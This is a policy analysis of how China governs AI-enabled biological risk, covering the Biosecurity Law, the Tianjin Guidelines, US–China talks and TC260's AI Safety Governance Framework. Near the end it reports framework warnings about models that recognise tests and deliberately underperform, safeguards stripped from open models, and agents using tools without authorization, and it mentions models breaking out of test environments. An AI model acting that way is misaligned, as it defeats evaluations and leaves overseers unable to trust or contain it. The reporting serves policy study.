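# China's approach to AI-enabled biological risk

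## The Biosecurity Law and the agencies it puts in charge

AI-enabled biological risk is the danger that artificial intelligence helps someone cause biological harm, which could happen in two main ways. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, could supply knowledge, for instance by helping a novice solve problems that used to require an expert. Biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data, could produce designs for proteins, genes or other biological material. Both are dual-use, meaning that the same abilities can be used for good or harm.

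China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers all kinds of biological danger, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on AI. The Chinese word for biosecurity, *shengwu anquan*, is broader than the English one. English-speaking specialists usually distinguish biosafety (preventing accidents) from biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse). Huang (2021) explained in *Assessing China's New Biosafety Law* that Chinese scientists treat protection against misuse, *shengwu anbao*, as one part of *shengwu anquan*, which also covers accidents and epidemics. Some English works therefore call the statute the Biosafety Law.

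The instruments differ in how binding they are. A law binds everyone, and the authorities can punish those who break it. Guidance from a standards body, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework of National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), carries no penalty of its own. A voluntary code, such as the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, depends on scientists and institutions choosing to follow it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, bans its member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons, and requires each to implement the ban in its national rules.

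### How the law came about

China already had nearly a hundred biosafety laws and regulations before 2020, but many of them were weak, according to Huang. *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Xue and Shang) found that ministries had relied heavily on "measures", a type of rule that in China tends to state principles and lacks effective punishments. Existing rules offered little basis for holding anyone to account when a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, created the world's first gene-edited babies in 2018. The international criticism that followed pushed the Biosecurity Law up the legislative agenda, according to *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* (Haynes, 2021).

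Work on the law began before COVID-19. The environment committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, led the drafting, and its chair, Gao Hucheng, presented a first version of 75 articles to the NPC's Standing Committee on 21 October 2019. In an explanation published with the final text in the official gazette (NPC Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国生物安全法*, 2020), Gao listed bioterrorism, the misuse of biotechnology and laboratory leaks as threats that were becoming prominent, alongside the older threats of epidemics and biological warfare.

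The pandemic then sped up the drafting. On 14 February 2020, three weeks into the Wuhan lockdown, Xi Jinping called for the law "as soon as possible", according to China Justice Observer's *China's First Biosecurity Law* (2020). The second draft, which the Standing Committee took up that April, contained much of what now matters for AI. The drafters specified three risk tiers for biotechnology research, restricted the riskier work to organisations established in China, and named the ministries in the national coordination body. They also removed the first draft's specific criminal penalties, because committee members wanted all crimes to be in the Criminal Law, which the legislature was amending at the time. Huang later criticised the statute for lacking prison terms, but the drafting record suggests they were left out because legislators wanted them in the Criminal Law instead.

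The Standing Committee adopted the law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. The final text has 88 articles in ten chapters. The National Health Commission's *Governments to cooperate to reduce biosecurity risks* (2020) says that the pandemic sped up the law's approval and that the law requires 11 basic systems, including early warning, information sharing and emergency response.

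The Biosecurity Law has had one small amendment so far. On 26 April 2024 the Standing Committee changed three laws in a single bill, which NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2024) described as technical clean-up after the 2023 reorganisation of the central government. The bill amended the Biosecurity Law to move authority over human genetic resources from the science ministry to the National Health Commission (Changhao, 2024, *China's New Tariff Law and "Law-Based Taxation"*). These resources are human tissue and cells containing genetic material, and the data that researchers derive from them. NPC Observer's tracking page, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, last updated in August 2025, shows no later change.

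### Who holds authority

Article 4 of the Biosecurity Law puts national biosecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Under Article 10, a "central leading body for national security" decides strategy and major policy, in the English version that China Daily hosts for the legislature (*Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2020). The article does not name this body, but the Asia Centre for Health Security lists the National Security Commission, a Party organ, as the strategic body for biosecurity.

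That central body sets up the National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism (the coordination mechanism). Its members under Article 11 are the State Council departments for health, agriculture, science and technology, and foreign affairs, together with "relevant military organs". Neither the CAC nor the industry ministry is on the list. But the Chinese text includes the word *deng* ("and so on") after the four civilian departments. The China Daily translation omits it, while LexisNexis China's version, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024), keeps it. In Chinese statutes the word often marks a list as open, so the leadership could probably add an AI regulator without going back to the legislature.

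The mechanism's work is mostly analytical. It organises the national monitoring and warning system (Article 14), runs regular risk assessments (Article 15), sets up a shared information platform (Article 16), promotes consistency between biosecurity standards in different fields (Article 19) and investigates the origin of major outbreaks and unexplained incidents (Article 22). An office handles daily business, and an expert committee under Article 12 advises on strategy and policy. No article lets the mechanism license a project, inspect a laboratory or fine anyone, so Haynes's description of it as a new enforcement entity seems too strong.

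Ministries and local governments hold those powers. Every province must have a coordination mechanism (Article 10), and local governments are responsible for biosecurity in their areas (Article 13). Departments at the county level and above carry out inspections, during which officials may enter premises, question people, copy records, seal sites and seize equipment (Articles 25 and 26).

The law divides the main fields as follows.

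| Field | Responsible bodies | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of human, animal and plant disease | Health, agriculture, forestry, customs and environment authorities | 27, 30 |
| Goods, people and organisms crossing the border | Customs | 23, 24 |
| Risk tiers for biotechnology research | Science, health and agriculture ministries, with others | 36 |
| Pathogen laboratories | Health and agriculture authorities; police for the physical security of high-level laboratories | 43, 46, 49 |
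| Human genetic resources | Science ministry until April 2024, National Health Commission since | 54, 56, 57 |
| Invasive species | Agriculture ministry, with others | 60 |
| Items usable for bioterrorism or biological weapons | "Relevant departments" of the State Council; military organs share the monitoring | 62, 63 |
| The armed forces' own biosecurity activities | Central Military Commission | 87 |

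The foreign ministry is a member of the mechanism, but the law does not put it in charge of any field. The law also names no lead ministry for biological weapons, the area where misuse of AI would matter most.

The 2023–24 reorganisation moved only part of the science ministry's biotechnology work. It began with a March 2023 plan that moved the China National Center for Biotechnology Development, which had housed the human genetic resources office, from the science ministry to the health commission (Jiang and Cui, 2024). A State Council order then made the health commission the regulator of human genetic resources from 1 May 2024, and Gu, You and colleagues (2024), in *《人类遗传资源管理条例》再次修订*, correctly expected the Biosecurity Law to be amended to match. The summary in UNEP's *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to Amend* lists Articles 54, 56, 57 and 80 as amended.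 It omits Article 79, which sets fines for collecting genetic resources without approval and also named the science ministry in 2020. This may be a slip, since it would be odd for one ministry to issue the approvals and another to punish those who lack them.

The amendment also left Article 36 unchanged, and Article 11 of the amended text still lists science and technology among the mechanism's members. The science ministry therefore still helps classify biotechnology research by risk, the part of its work closest to AI-assisted biology.

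### The rules for biotechnology, materials and weapons

Chapter IV of the law governs biotechnology research, development and application. Article 34 bans any such activity that endangers public health, damages biological resources or harms ecosystems and biodiversity. Article 35 makes each organisation responsible for the safety of its own work, including staff training, follow-up checks and regular reports.

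Under Article 36, the state classifies research and development as high, medium or low risk according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Xue and Shang trace risk classes for genetic engineering in China back to 1993. The science, health and agriculture ministries write the criteria and the lists of activities, but Article 37 requires those who do the research to classify their own projects, watch for changes in the risk and respond to them.

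Article 38 allows only a legal person established in China, such as a company, university or institute, to do high-risk or medium-risk work, so an individual working alone cannot lawfully do it for any purpose. The legal person needs either an approval or a filing with the authorities, but the article does not specify which tier requires which. Both tiers require a risk assessment, a plan for preventing and controlling the risks, and an emergency plan. Low-risk projects carry only the general duties.

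The Biosecurity Law requires organizations that buy or import "important equipment" or "special biological factors" on a control list to register them so that the authorities can trace them. Individuals may not buy or own these items (Article 39). Chapter V regulates pathogen laboratories. Individuals may not set one up or experiment with pathogens (Article 44). Experiments must take place in a laboratory with the right protection level (Article 45), and a high-level laboratory needs permission from provincial or higher health or agriculture authorities before it works with highly dangerous pathogens (Article 46).

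Much of this depends on lists and standards that the law leaves to ministries. Huang noted in 2021 that the law gave no details of the control list's contents, and compared the whole statute to an American strategy document that sets principles for later rules. Haynes took a similar view. The criticism is fair about enforcement, but loose wording has an advantage for AI because ministries can extend a list to a new technology much faster than a legislature can rewrite a law.

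Chapter VII deals with bioterrorism and biological weapons. Article 61 bans anyone from developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons. It also bans instigating, financing or assisting others to develop or obtain them "in any way". Article 62 requires State Council departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism or to make weapons, and to supervise the listed items. Under Article 63, civilian departments and military bodies monitor how people acquire, make, transfer, import and export these items.

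Article 85 closely follows the BWC in defining biological weapons. Its definition covers microbes, other biological agents and toxins of types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. In the gazette's Chinese text, it applies to these agents and toxins whatever their origin or method of production, a point the China Daily translation garbles. A toxin designed with an AI model would therefore count just as a natural one does.

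The fines vary a good deal with the offence:

- **Banned biotechnology activity (Article 74):** 1 million to 10 million yuan, the upper figure being about $1.5 million at 2021 rates. If the illegal gains reach 1 million yuan, the fine is instead 10 to 20 times those gains. The managers and staff responsible pay 100,000 to 200,000 yuan each and face a ban from the field for between ten years and life.
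- **Breaking the national safety norms for research (Article 75):** a warning and possibly 20,000 to 200,000 yuan. For those who refuse to correct the problem or cause serious consequences, the authorities stop the work and impose 200,000 to 2 million yuan. (The China Daily translation wrongly repeats the lower range here.)
- **Breaking the control-list rules, or running a pathogen laboratory or experiment as an individual (Article 78):** confiscation of illegal gains, a warning and possibly 100,000 to 1 million yuan.
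- **Taking or keeping human genetic resources without approval (Article 79):** 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or 5 to 10 times the illegal gains if these exceed 1 million. Foreign organisations and individuals face 1 million to 10 million yuan under Article 80, with a multiple of 10 to 20 once their gains reach 1 million.

The law sets no fine specifically for doing high-risk research without the approval or filing that Article 38 requires; Article 75 is probably the closest fit. It also sets no fine for breaking the weapons ban in Article 61. Such cases fall under Article 82, which applies criminal law to violations that amount to crimes and provides for civil liability where someone suffers harm.

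### Whether the law reaches an AI model

The 2020 Chinese text does not mention artificial intelligence, algorithms or software in any of its 88 articles. Gao's 2019 explanation and the April 2020 report on changes to the draft do not mention them either. The 2024 amendment only reassigned authority over human genetic resources, so this is also true of the current law. The closest terms in it are "technology", "data" and "information".

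The Biosecurity Law still covers AI-assisted biology, because the duties in Chapter IV apply to activities, whatever tools people use. An institute that uses an AI design tool to modify a virus is doing biotechnology research, so it must classify the project by risk and, for the higher tiers, obtain approval or file a record. Article 37 also requires institutes to watch for changes in risk. Arguably, this means an institute should reassess a project if a new AI model makes it more dangerous than it was when classified.

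It is harder to say whether the chapter covers the model's developer. That depends largely on how Article 85 defines biotechnology research, development and application. The gazette text describes research, technical development and application that use scientific and engineering principles to understand, modify, synthesise or use living things. A company that trains a biological design tool on viral proteins could well fit, because its engineers are developing technology to understand or modify organisms. The counterargument is that the company handles only sequence data, not living things, and that every example of risk in the chapter's history concerned work on real organisms or people. The broader reading seems better for specialised tools, because the definition includes "understanding" and doesn't require physical contact. It is much weaker for a general chatbot, because teaching a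 model to answer questions on every subject is not research on organisms, even if the model learns a lot of biology along the way.

Even on the broad reading, the tiers and approvals in Articles 36 to 38 apply only to research and development, while Articles 34 and 35 also cover the application of biotechnology. A company that only offers a finished design tool to customers might therefore have to manage the risks of its service without needing approval to run it. Article 41 requires the authorities to keep evaluating applications of biotechnology and to act if they find a risk.

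The weapons ban applies to AI more directly than some other provisions. It covers assistance "in any way", which includes knowingly using a model to help someone else obtain a biological weapon. It is doubtful whether the ban also covers a developer who never knew of the misuse, and Article 61 doesn't settle the question because it doesn't mention knowledge or intent. The model itself is not a biological weapon, because the definition covers equipment only if it is designed for using biological agents in hostile acts or armed conflict.

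Articles 18 and 62 may be the most practical way to regulate biological design tools. Both provide for lists that include "technology", and a ministry could add a class of these tools to either list without any change to the law. Article 20 also provides for a security review of major matters and activities "in the biological field" that may affect national security, which could plausibly include the release of a powerful design tool.

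Anyone who gives foreign organisations or individuals access to information on Chinese human genetic resources must report it beforehand and submit a copy of the information (Article 57). In China Daily's version, the definition of that information includes "data or other information" that comes from genetic material. This plainly covers a human genome dataset for training a model, but it is much less clear that it covers the trained model.

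The remaining controls apply only to physical things and places. An AI model is not a "biological factor", which Article 85 defines as an animal, plant, microorganism, toxin or other bioactive substance, and it would take a very generous reading of Article 39 to call it "important equipment". Laboratory machinery that carries out a model's designs could be listed as such equipment. The pathogen rules of Chapter V likewise do not apply until someone has a sample or a laboratory, but they are strict from then on. A person who experiments with a pathogen at home breaks Article 44 and faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, whether or not they were following a chatbot's advice.

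## The Tianjin Guidelines and China's diplomacy on biological weapons

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, a voluntary code from 2021, address some issues that the Biosecurity Law may not cover. They developed from a proposal that China and Pakistan made under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

### Where the guidelines came from

BWC members meet every few years at a Review Conference to review the treaty. At the sixth, in 2006, they agreed that codes of conduct were important for raising awareness and that governments should encourage them, according to the *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (2021) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Some governments and research bodies adopted codes that dealt with misuse, but many did not.

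In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a "Model Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists" to the BWC's Eighth Review Conference. Experts at Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy had drafted it. The two countries submitted a follow-up paper in 2018, and that June the university, the Chinese foreign ministry and the BWC's support unit held an international workshop in Tianjin. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a former chair of BWC meetings, suggested there that the proposal be named after the city, according to *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (2021), by Wang, Song and Zhang of Tianjin University.

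In January 2021, Tianjin University began redrafting the text with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in the United States, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies. They ran two online workshops, on 8 April and 26 May, with more than 20 scientists from 16 countries. The drafters kept in close touch with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The partnership endorsed the finished text on 7 July 2021.

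In September 2021, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent the guidelines to the Secretary-General. In *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2021) credited discussions among scientists from 21 countries and asked the UN to circulate the text as a General Assembly document. Circulation puts a text on the record but does not mean that the Assembly approved it.

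### The ten principles, and how they would apply to AI

The guidelines concentrate on deliberate misuse, though they describe accidental harm as equally important. In brief, the principles are:

1. Ethical standards: scientists should use bioscience for peaceful purposes and guard against malicious uses.
2. Laws and norms: they should know and follow the rules on biological research, including the ban on biological weapons, and help to improve them.
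3. Responsible conduct: they should act with integrity, be aware that their work could have weapons uses, and help prevent the misuse of biological products, data, expertise and equipment.
4. Research participants: they should protect the welfare of human and non-human subjects.
5. Research process: they should identify and manage risks at every stage of a project, under proper oversight.
6. Education and training: they and their professional associations should keep the scientific community well trained, with regular teaching on ethics.
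7. Publication: scientists and journals should weigh the benefits of sharing findings against the harm that could follow.
8. Public engagement: scientists should explain their work, answer public concerns and argue for peaceful uses.
9. Institutions: research, funding and regulatory bodies should keep their expertise and facilities from serving harmful ends, and should monitor and reduce risks.
10. International cooperation: scientists should share good practice across borders and offer expert help against biological threats.

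The text does not mention AI, which is unsurprising because it dates from July 2021, sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But its wording is broad enough to cover a good deal of AI work, since it refers to "data" and "expertise" as well as equipment, and to research in general as well as experiments on organisms. The principles on managing risk, publishing findings and the duties of institutions (5, 7 and 9) are the most relevant to AI.

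Suppose a university laboratory wants to train a biological design tool on a large set of protein sequences, some of them from viruses. Under principle 5, the team would consider misuse before training starts. It might leave out the most sensitive sequences if the tool can do its job without them, and after training it would check the model for unintended dangerous abilities. Principle 7 would apply when the team wants to publish. The team could describe its method and results in a paper but withhold the trained parameters, or let approved users run the model on the university's own servers. The decision about release deserves particular care because the team can't recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Principle 9 would require the university to have someone outside the team review these choices.

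The guidelines apply to this work however broadly the authorities interpret the Biosecurity Law, but the guidelines do not specify which data are too sensitive, what test result should stop a release, or who decides when the team and the university disagree. They are also written for bioscientists, so engineers at a company that makes a general chatbot could easily be unaware of them, even if their model answers biology questions better than most graduate students.

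### The attempt to win endorsement in 2022

China and Pakistan asked the Ninth Review Conference to endorse the guidelines and encourage people to adopt them voluntarily. They also wanted members to share their experience of spreading the guidelines and report back to the Tenth Review Conference.

The conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent a delegation to urge endorsement of the Tianjin Guidelines, according to its announcement *Center for Health Security Experts Attend Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2022). China held a lunchtime briefing there with Tianjin University and London Metropolitan University on teaching biosecurity in support of the guidelines.

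The guidelines had broad support, but negotiators left them out of the final document. The conference worked by consensus, so a few objectors could remove almost anything. In CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), the veteran observer Richard Guthrie listed the endorsement of the guidelines among several popular items that negotiators dropped while seeking agreement. Others included a database for assistance to countries under attack and every reference to gender. In CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie called the process "consensus by deletion" and blamed a very small share of delegations for blocking progress on cooperation and compliance, but did not identify who objected to the guidelines. The omission probably had more to do with the poor state of the conference than with the ten principles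 themselves.

There is much better evidence that the guidelines have been distributed than that institutions have adopted them. The text exists in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The InterAcademy Partnership and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent it to their members, and Shang and Dando (2022) presented a survey on related teaching to the Geneva conference in *Biosecurity education in support of the Tianjin Guidelines*. None of this shows that any university or company rewrote its code of conduct or turned down a project because of the guidelines.

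Before the conference, an article on the InterAcademy Partnership's website explained why endorsement mattered, using the example of the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a similar code for chemists that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) commissioned in 2015. Professional associations built the Hague code into chemists' training, which the article attributed partly to the OPCW's support. The Tianjin Guidelines still lack equivalent backing from the BWC.

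### Whether a voluntary code is worth having

The case for a voluntary code is mostly practical. Governments that cannot agree on a binding text may still accept ten general principles, and the United States and China both supported drafting the Tianjin Guidelines. Institutions can adopt the principles quickly and tailor them to their own work without waiting for legislation. Wang and colleagues also argue that biotechnology has become too accessible for states to control through law enforcement alone.

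The code has no inspections, reporting duties or penalties, so it imposes no consequences on anyone who ignores it. Even the modest exchange of experience that China and Pakistan proposed was dropped at the 2022 conference. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has made a similar complaint about international rules more broadly. Xiao warned in an essay that AI models with their safeguards removed could make bioterrorism easier, while the international rules on AI consist mainly of non-binding principles and the BWC has no legally binding way to verify compliance. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China and Singapore, summarised the essay in late 2025.

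A code of conduct will not stop someone who wants to build a weapon, but the Tianjin Guidelines could influence well-meaning scientists who have not thought about misuse, such as a team that posts a powerful model online because everyone else in the field does. The guidelines are much less likely to restrain a company whose competitors would gain by releasing first, so the lack of enforcement is a more serious weakness in AI than in most academic biology.

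### AI and biological weapons in China's diplomacy since 2025

On 27 November 2025 the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control, which sets out policy and has no legal force. In it, the government warned that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were becoming "increasingly prominent". The paper's section on biological weapons did not mention AI.

This omission is weak evidence that the government was unconcerned about the biological risk. *AI Safety in China* suggested that the government may just have wanted to publicise a workshop on AI and chemical safety it had recently hosted with the OPCW. Other Chinese bodies had already raised the biological risk, including TC260 in the second edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework that September. Still, the white paper was the central government's most authoritative recent statement on arms control,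 and it did not connect AI with the BWC despite a natural opportunity to do so.

That same month, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, went further by proposing joint restrictions on the use of AI in sensitive chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields. It also proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting the deployment of a model. But the official accounts of the conference's main sessions did not discuss AI safety.

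INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (December 2025) contains the most detailed proposals with Chinese backing. INHR is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva that runs an unofficial dialogue between Chinese, American and other experts. Fourteen organisations endorsed the 20 recommendations, including INHR, Johns Hopkins and four Chinese participants: Tianjin University's biosafety centre, Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

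The recommendations cover both general-purpose models and models trained on biological data, and focus on harm that could have a global impact. The signatories said governments should set standards for testing models before release and build their own capacity to look for dangerous abilities. For biological models, governments could add a risk assessment before development begins. They should also consider when to limit access to a model's parameters and training data, and introduce screening rules for companies that make synthetic DNA. The signatories also suggested a mechanism under the BWC to give member states scientific advice on AI.

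A footnote describes the Tianjin Guidelines as a "useful example and precedent" for codes of conduct in this area. But the signatories also asked governments to require the most important safety evaluations, and to consider mandates where competition keeps companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. Tianjin University's centre, which drafted the original voluntary code, has therefore endorsed binding rules for at least some AI models.

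The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, have also issued a joint statement, which draws on unofficial US–China talks about biosecurity. They asked the international community to:

- make it a shared priority to prevent misuse by non-state actors;
- assess new biological risks together, including those from AI;
- invest in technical safeguards for AI used in biology;
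- pursue mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and of the customers who place them;
- help experts develop common standards for overseeing dual-use research;
- guard against "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which both organisations believe nobody should ever create;
- train the next generation of biosecurity specialists.

Neither document commits the Chinese government to anything, but they show that well-placed experts in both countries can agree on fairly specific measures, especially when the threat is terrorism and neither side has to discuss what the other's government might do.

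### What the China–US talks have produced

The official talks have been much less specific. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin new discussions on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. CFR's *Beyond Taiwan* described the aim as keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. According to China's account of the Washington summit in September, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi suggested that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Either goal could cover bioterrorism.

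The September summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions biology, although the Chinese foreign ministry answered a question about AI and biological weapons that month. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. An attempted biological attack with help from an AI model ought clearly to qualify, but the governments have not publicly confirmed that it would.

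Nathan Paxton, a biosecurity specialist, had urged the two leaders to start work on AI and bioweapons in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on 24 September. Paxton worried about misperception between governments as well as terrorists. If Washington tries to shut China out of a powerful dual-use technology, Beijing may suspect American intentions in other areas, including biological weapons, and each side's precautions could then alarm the other. Paxton offered no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way, but the mechanism is plausible, and talks about biological misuse would reduce the danger with little effort.

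The November meeting in Shenzhen added little on this point. Beforehand, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is probably the most promising opening, because such tests could cover biological misuse without a new treaty. After the meeting, Trump said both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The firmest result Bessent described was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

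As of early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments had announced no commitment specifically on AI and biological misuse. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

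## How the AI Safety Governance Framework treats biological weapons

China's main official guidance on AI and biological weapons is the AI Safety Governance Framework, of which TC260 has published a new edition every September since 2024.

### TC260 and the CAC

TC260 belongs to China's national standards administration, but on AI it works under the internet regulator, the CAC. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that the committee organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. The notice of the release from Xinhua (新华网), *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre among the drafting organisations. It mentions other institutes and companies only in general terms and names no health or biosecurity body.

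TC260 recently set up an AI safety working group, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, chairs the group, and the vice-chairs come from cybersecurity, telecoms and police institutes. No health or biosecurity body is in the leadership. Such bodies could still contribute as ordinary members or reviewers, and TC260 would need them, because virologists can judge which biological data are dangerous far better than network engineers can.

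The framework does not bind companies, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television. Wen added that companies that follow it may win more trust from customers, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that a non-binding framework also suits the CAC, which can steer the industry through TC260 without writing new binding rules.

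### Weapons knowledge in the 2024 and 2025 editions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Biological weapons come under the second heading, in a passage on the misuse of dual-use items and technologies that also covers AI-designed cyberweapons. The framework warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Unlike the English "CBRN", the usual Chinese grouping includes missiles and leaves out radiological weapons.

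Two of the technical countermeasures in Framework 1.0 directly concern biological weapons. The first is to select training data strictly so that it contains no sensitive data from high-risk fields such as biological weapons. The second is to improve tracing of the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. TC260 addressed its technical measures to developers, service providers and users together. In practice, only developers can decide what goes into the training data, and tracing mostly falls to service providers, who can see what customers ask.

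The 2024 edition devotes only a few lines to biological risk, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* fairly credited the document as a whole with a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That edition does not define "sensitive data", set a level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, or explain how a company should test for that level.

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), the new edition moved from a static list of risks to governance over an AI system's whole life cycle. It also gave weapons a fuller entry of their own, still among the application risks. The entry's heading refers to a "loss of control" over the knowledge and capabilities behind nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

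In the framework, "loss of control" means that the authorities can no longer control who has weapons knowledge. In AI safety, the phrase usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. States have long limited the spread of such weapons partly by restricting materials and expertise, and TC260 was concerned that AI could make those restrictions ineffective by giving extremists and terrorists the expertise.

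Framework 2.0 is also more specific about the cause, describing two routes by which a model could supply the knowledge. The first is training on very broad collections of text, which include the basic theory behind these weapons. The second is retrieval-augmented generation, used in many systems, in which the software looks up documents when a user asks a question and the model bases its answer on them. A model with retrieval can therefore help with a subject that was barely present in its training data. TC260 kept excluding sensitive data as a safeguard in 2.0, but this addresses only the first route.

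In a separate passage of the 2025 edition, TC260 treated biology as a matter of research ethics, warning that AI lowers the barriers to research in ethically sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, which could bring in people who ignore ethical limits. This is a natural worry for Chinese officials after the gene-editing scandal of 2018. The passage belongs to a third class of "derivative" risks, meaning wider effects on society, which Wen described as an addition of the second edition. The 2024 edition has only two classes, although Geopolitechs attributes the third to it as well. The framework treats a terrorist who wants a weapon and a researcher who ignores ethical rules as separate problems, although the same biological design tool could help both.

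*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in Framework 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models. This concern is important for biology because China's leading developers release many of their models with open weights.

The 2025 edition also introduced principles for grading risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. Scale is a less useful measure for biological weapons than for false information, where the harm grows with the audience. A biological design tool with two hundred users could do more damage than a chatbot with a hundred million if one of those users has the skill and the intent. The principles allow assessors to correct for this by giving most weight to the other two criteria, but don't require it.

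### The 2026 edition and the CAC's warning

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Its preface is mainly about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The main concerns are automated cyberattacks, the spread of online dangers into the physical world, and models that improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. Neither the preface nor the chapter of principles mentions biology, though the principles call for work on shared norms for "catastrophic" AI risks and for prompt action against threats to human survival. Xinhua's notice and a longer explainer from state radio, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), do not mention biology either. These omissions show that biology was not what the CAC and TC260 wanted to publicise. They do not establish that TC260 has dropped the weapons risk, because an introduction and two news items are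 a poor guide to such a long document.

Several passages in version 3.0 of the framework are relevant to biological misuse, though they do not mention it. In the most important one, TC260 acknowledged that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot repair every copy once a fault appears. It also criticised closed models because outsiders have trouble checking the safety rules that companies set for them.

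The framework also warns that models may deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities. The drafters cited reports of models that recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse. A test of biological knowledge is useful only if the model tries to answer correctly, so this behaviour could lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than its scores suggest.

Framework 3.0 also has separate entries for agents and for "embodied" AI, which acts through robots and other machines. These entries could apply to AI that runs laboratory work, since the listed risks include agents that use tools without authorization and physical errors that injure people. But the examples of embodied AI come from factories, surgery, transport, care work and warehouses, not biological laboratories. The entries also mostly concern systems that malfunction or that attackers hijack, rather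 than systems such as a laboratory robot that correctly carries out a malicious user's instructions.

央广网 reported that government departments are to improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies are to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Such a system would be a reasonable way to test models for biological risk, but Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's support centre, said in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

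Two weeks before the release, at a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk. Discussing misuse, Wang said that AI had made it easier to enter ethically sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, and that this could lead to breaches of research ethics, according to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

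Concordia AI headlined its next briefing with China's AI regulator flagging "AIxBio risks". The headline is accurate, but Wang's statement was narrower than English-speaking readers might assume. Wang did not mention terrorism or biological weapons, and the wording is much closer to the ethics passage of Framework 2.0 than to its passage on weapons. Wang also covered these risks in a single clause, while describing cyberattacks and models that had broken out of test environments in detail.

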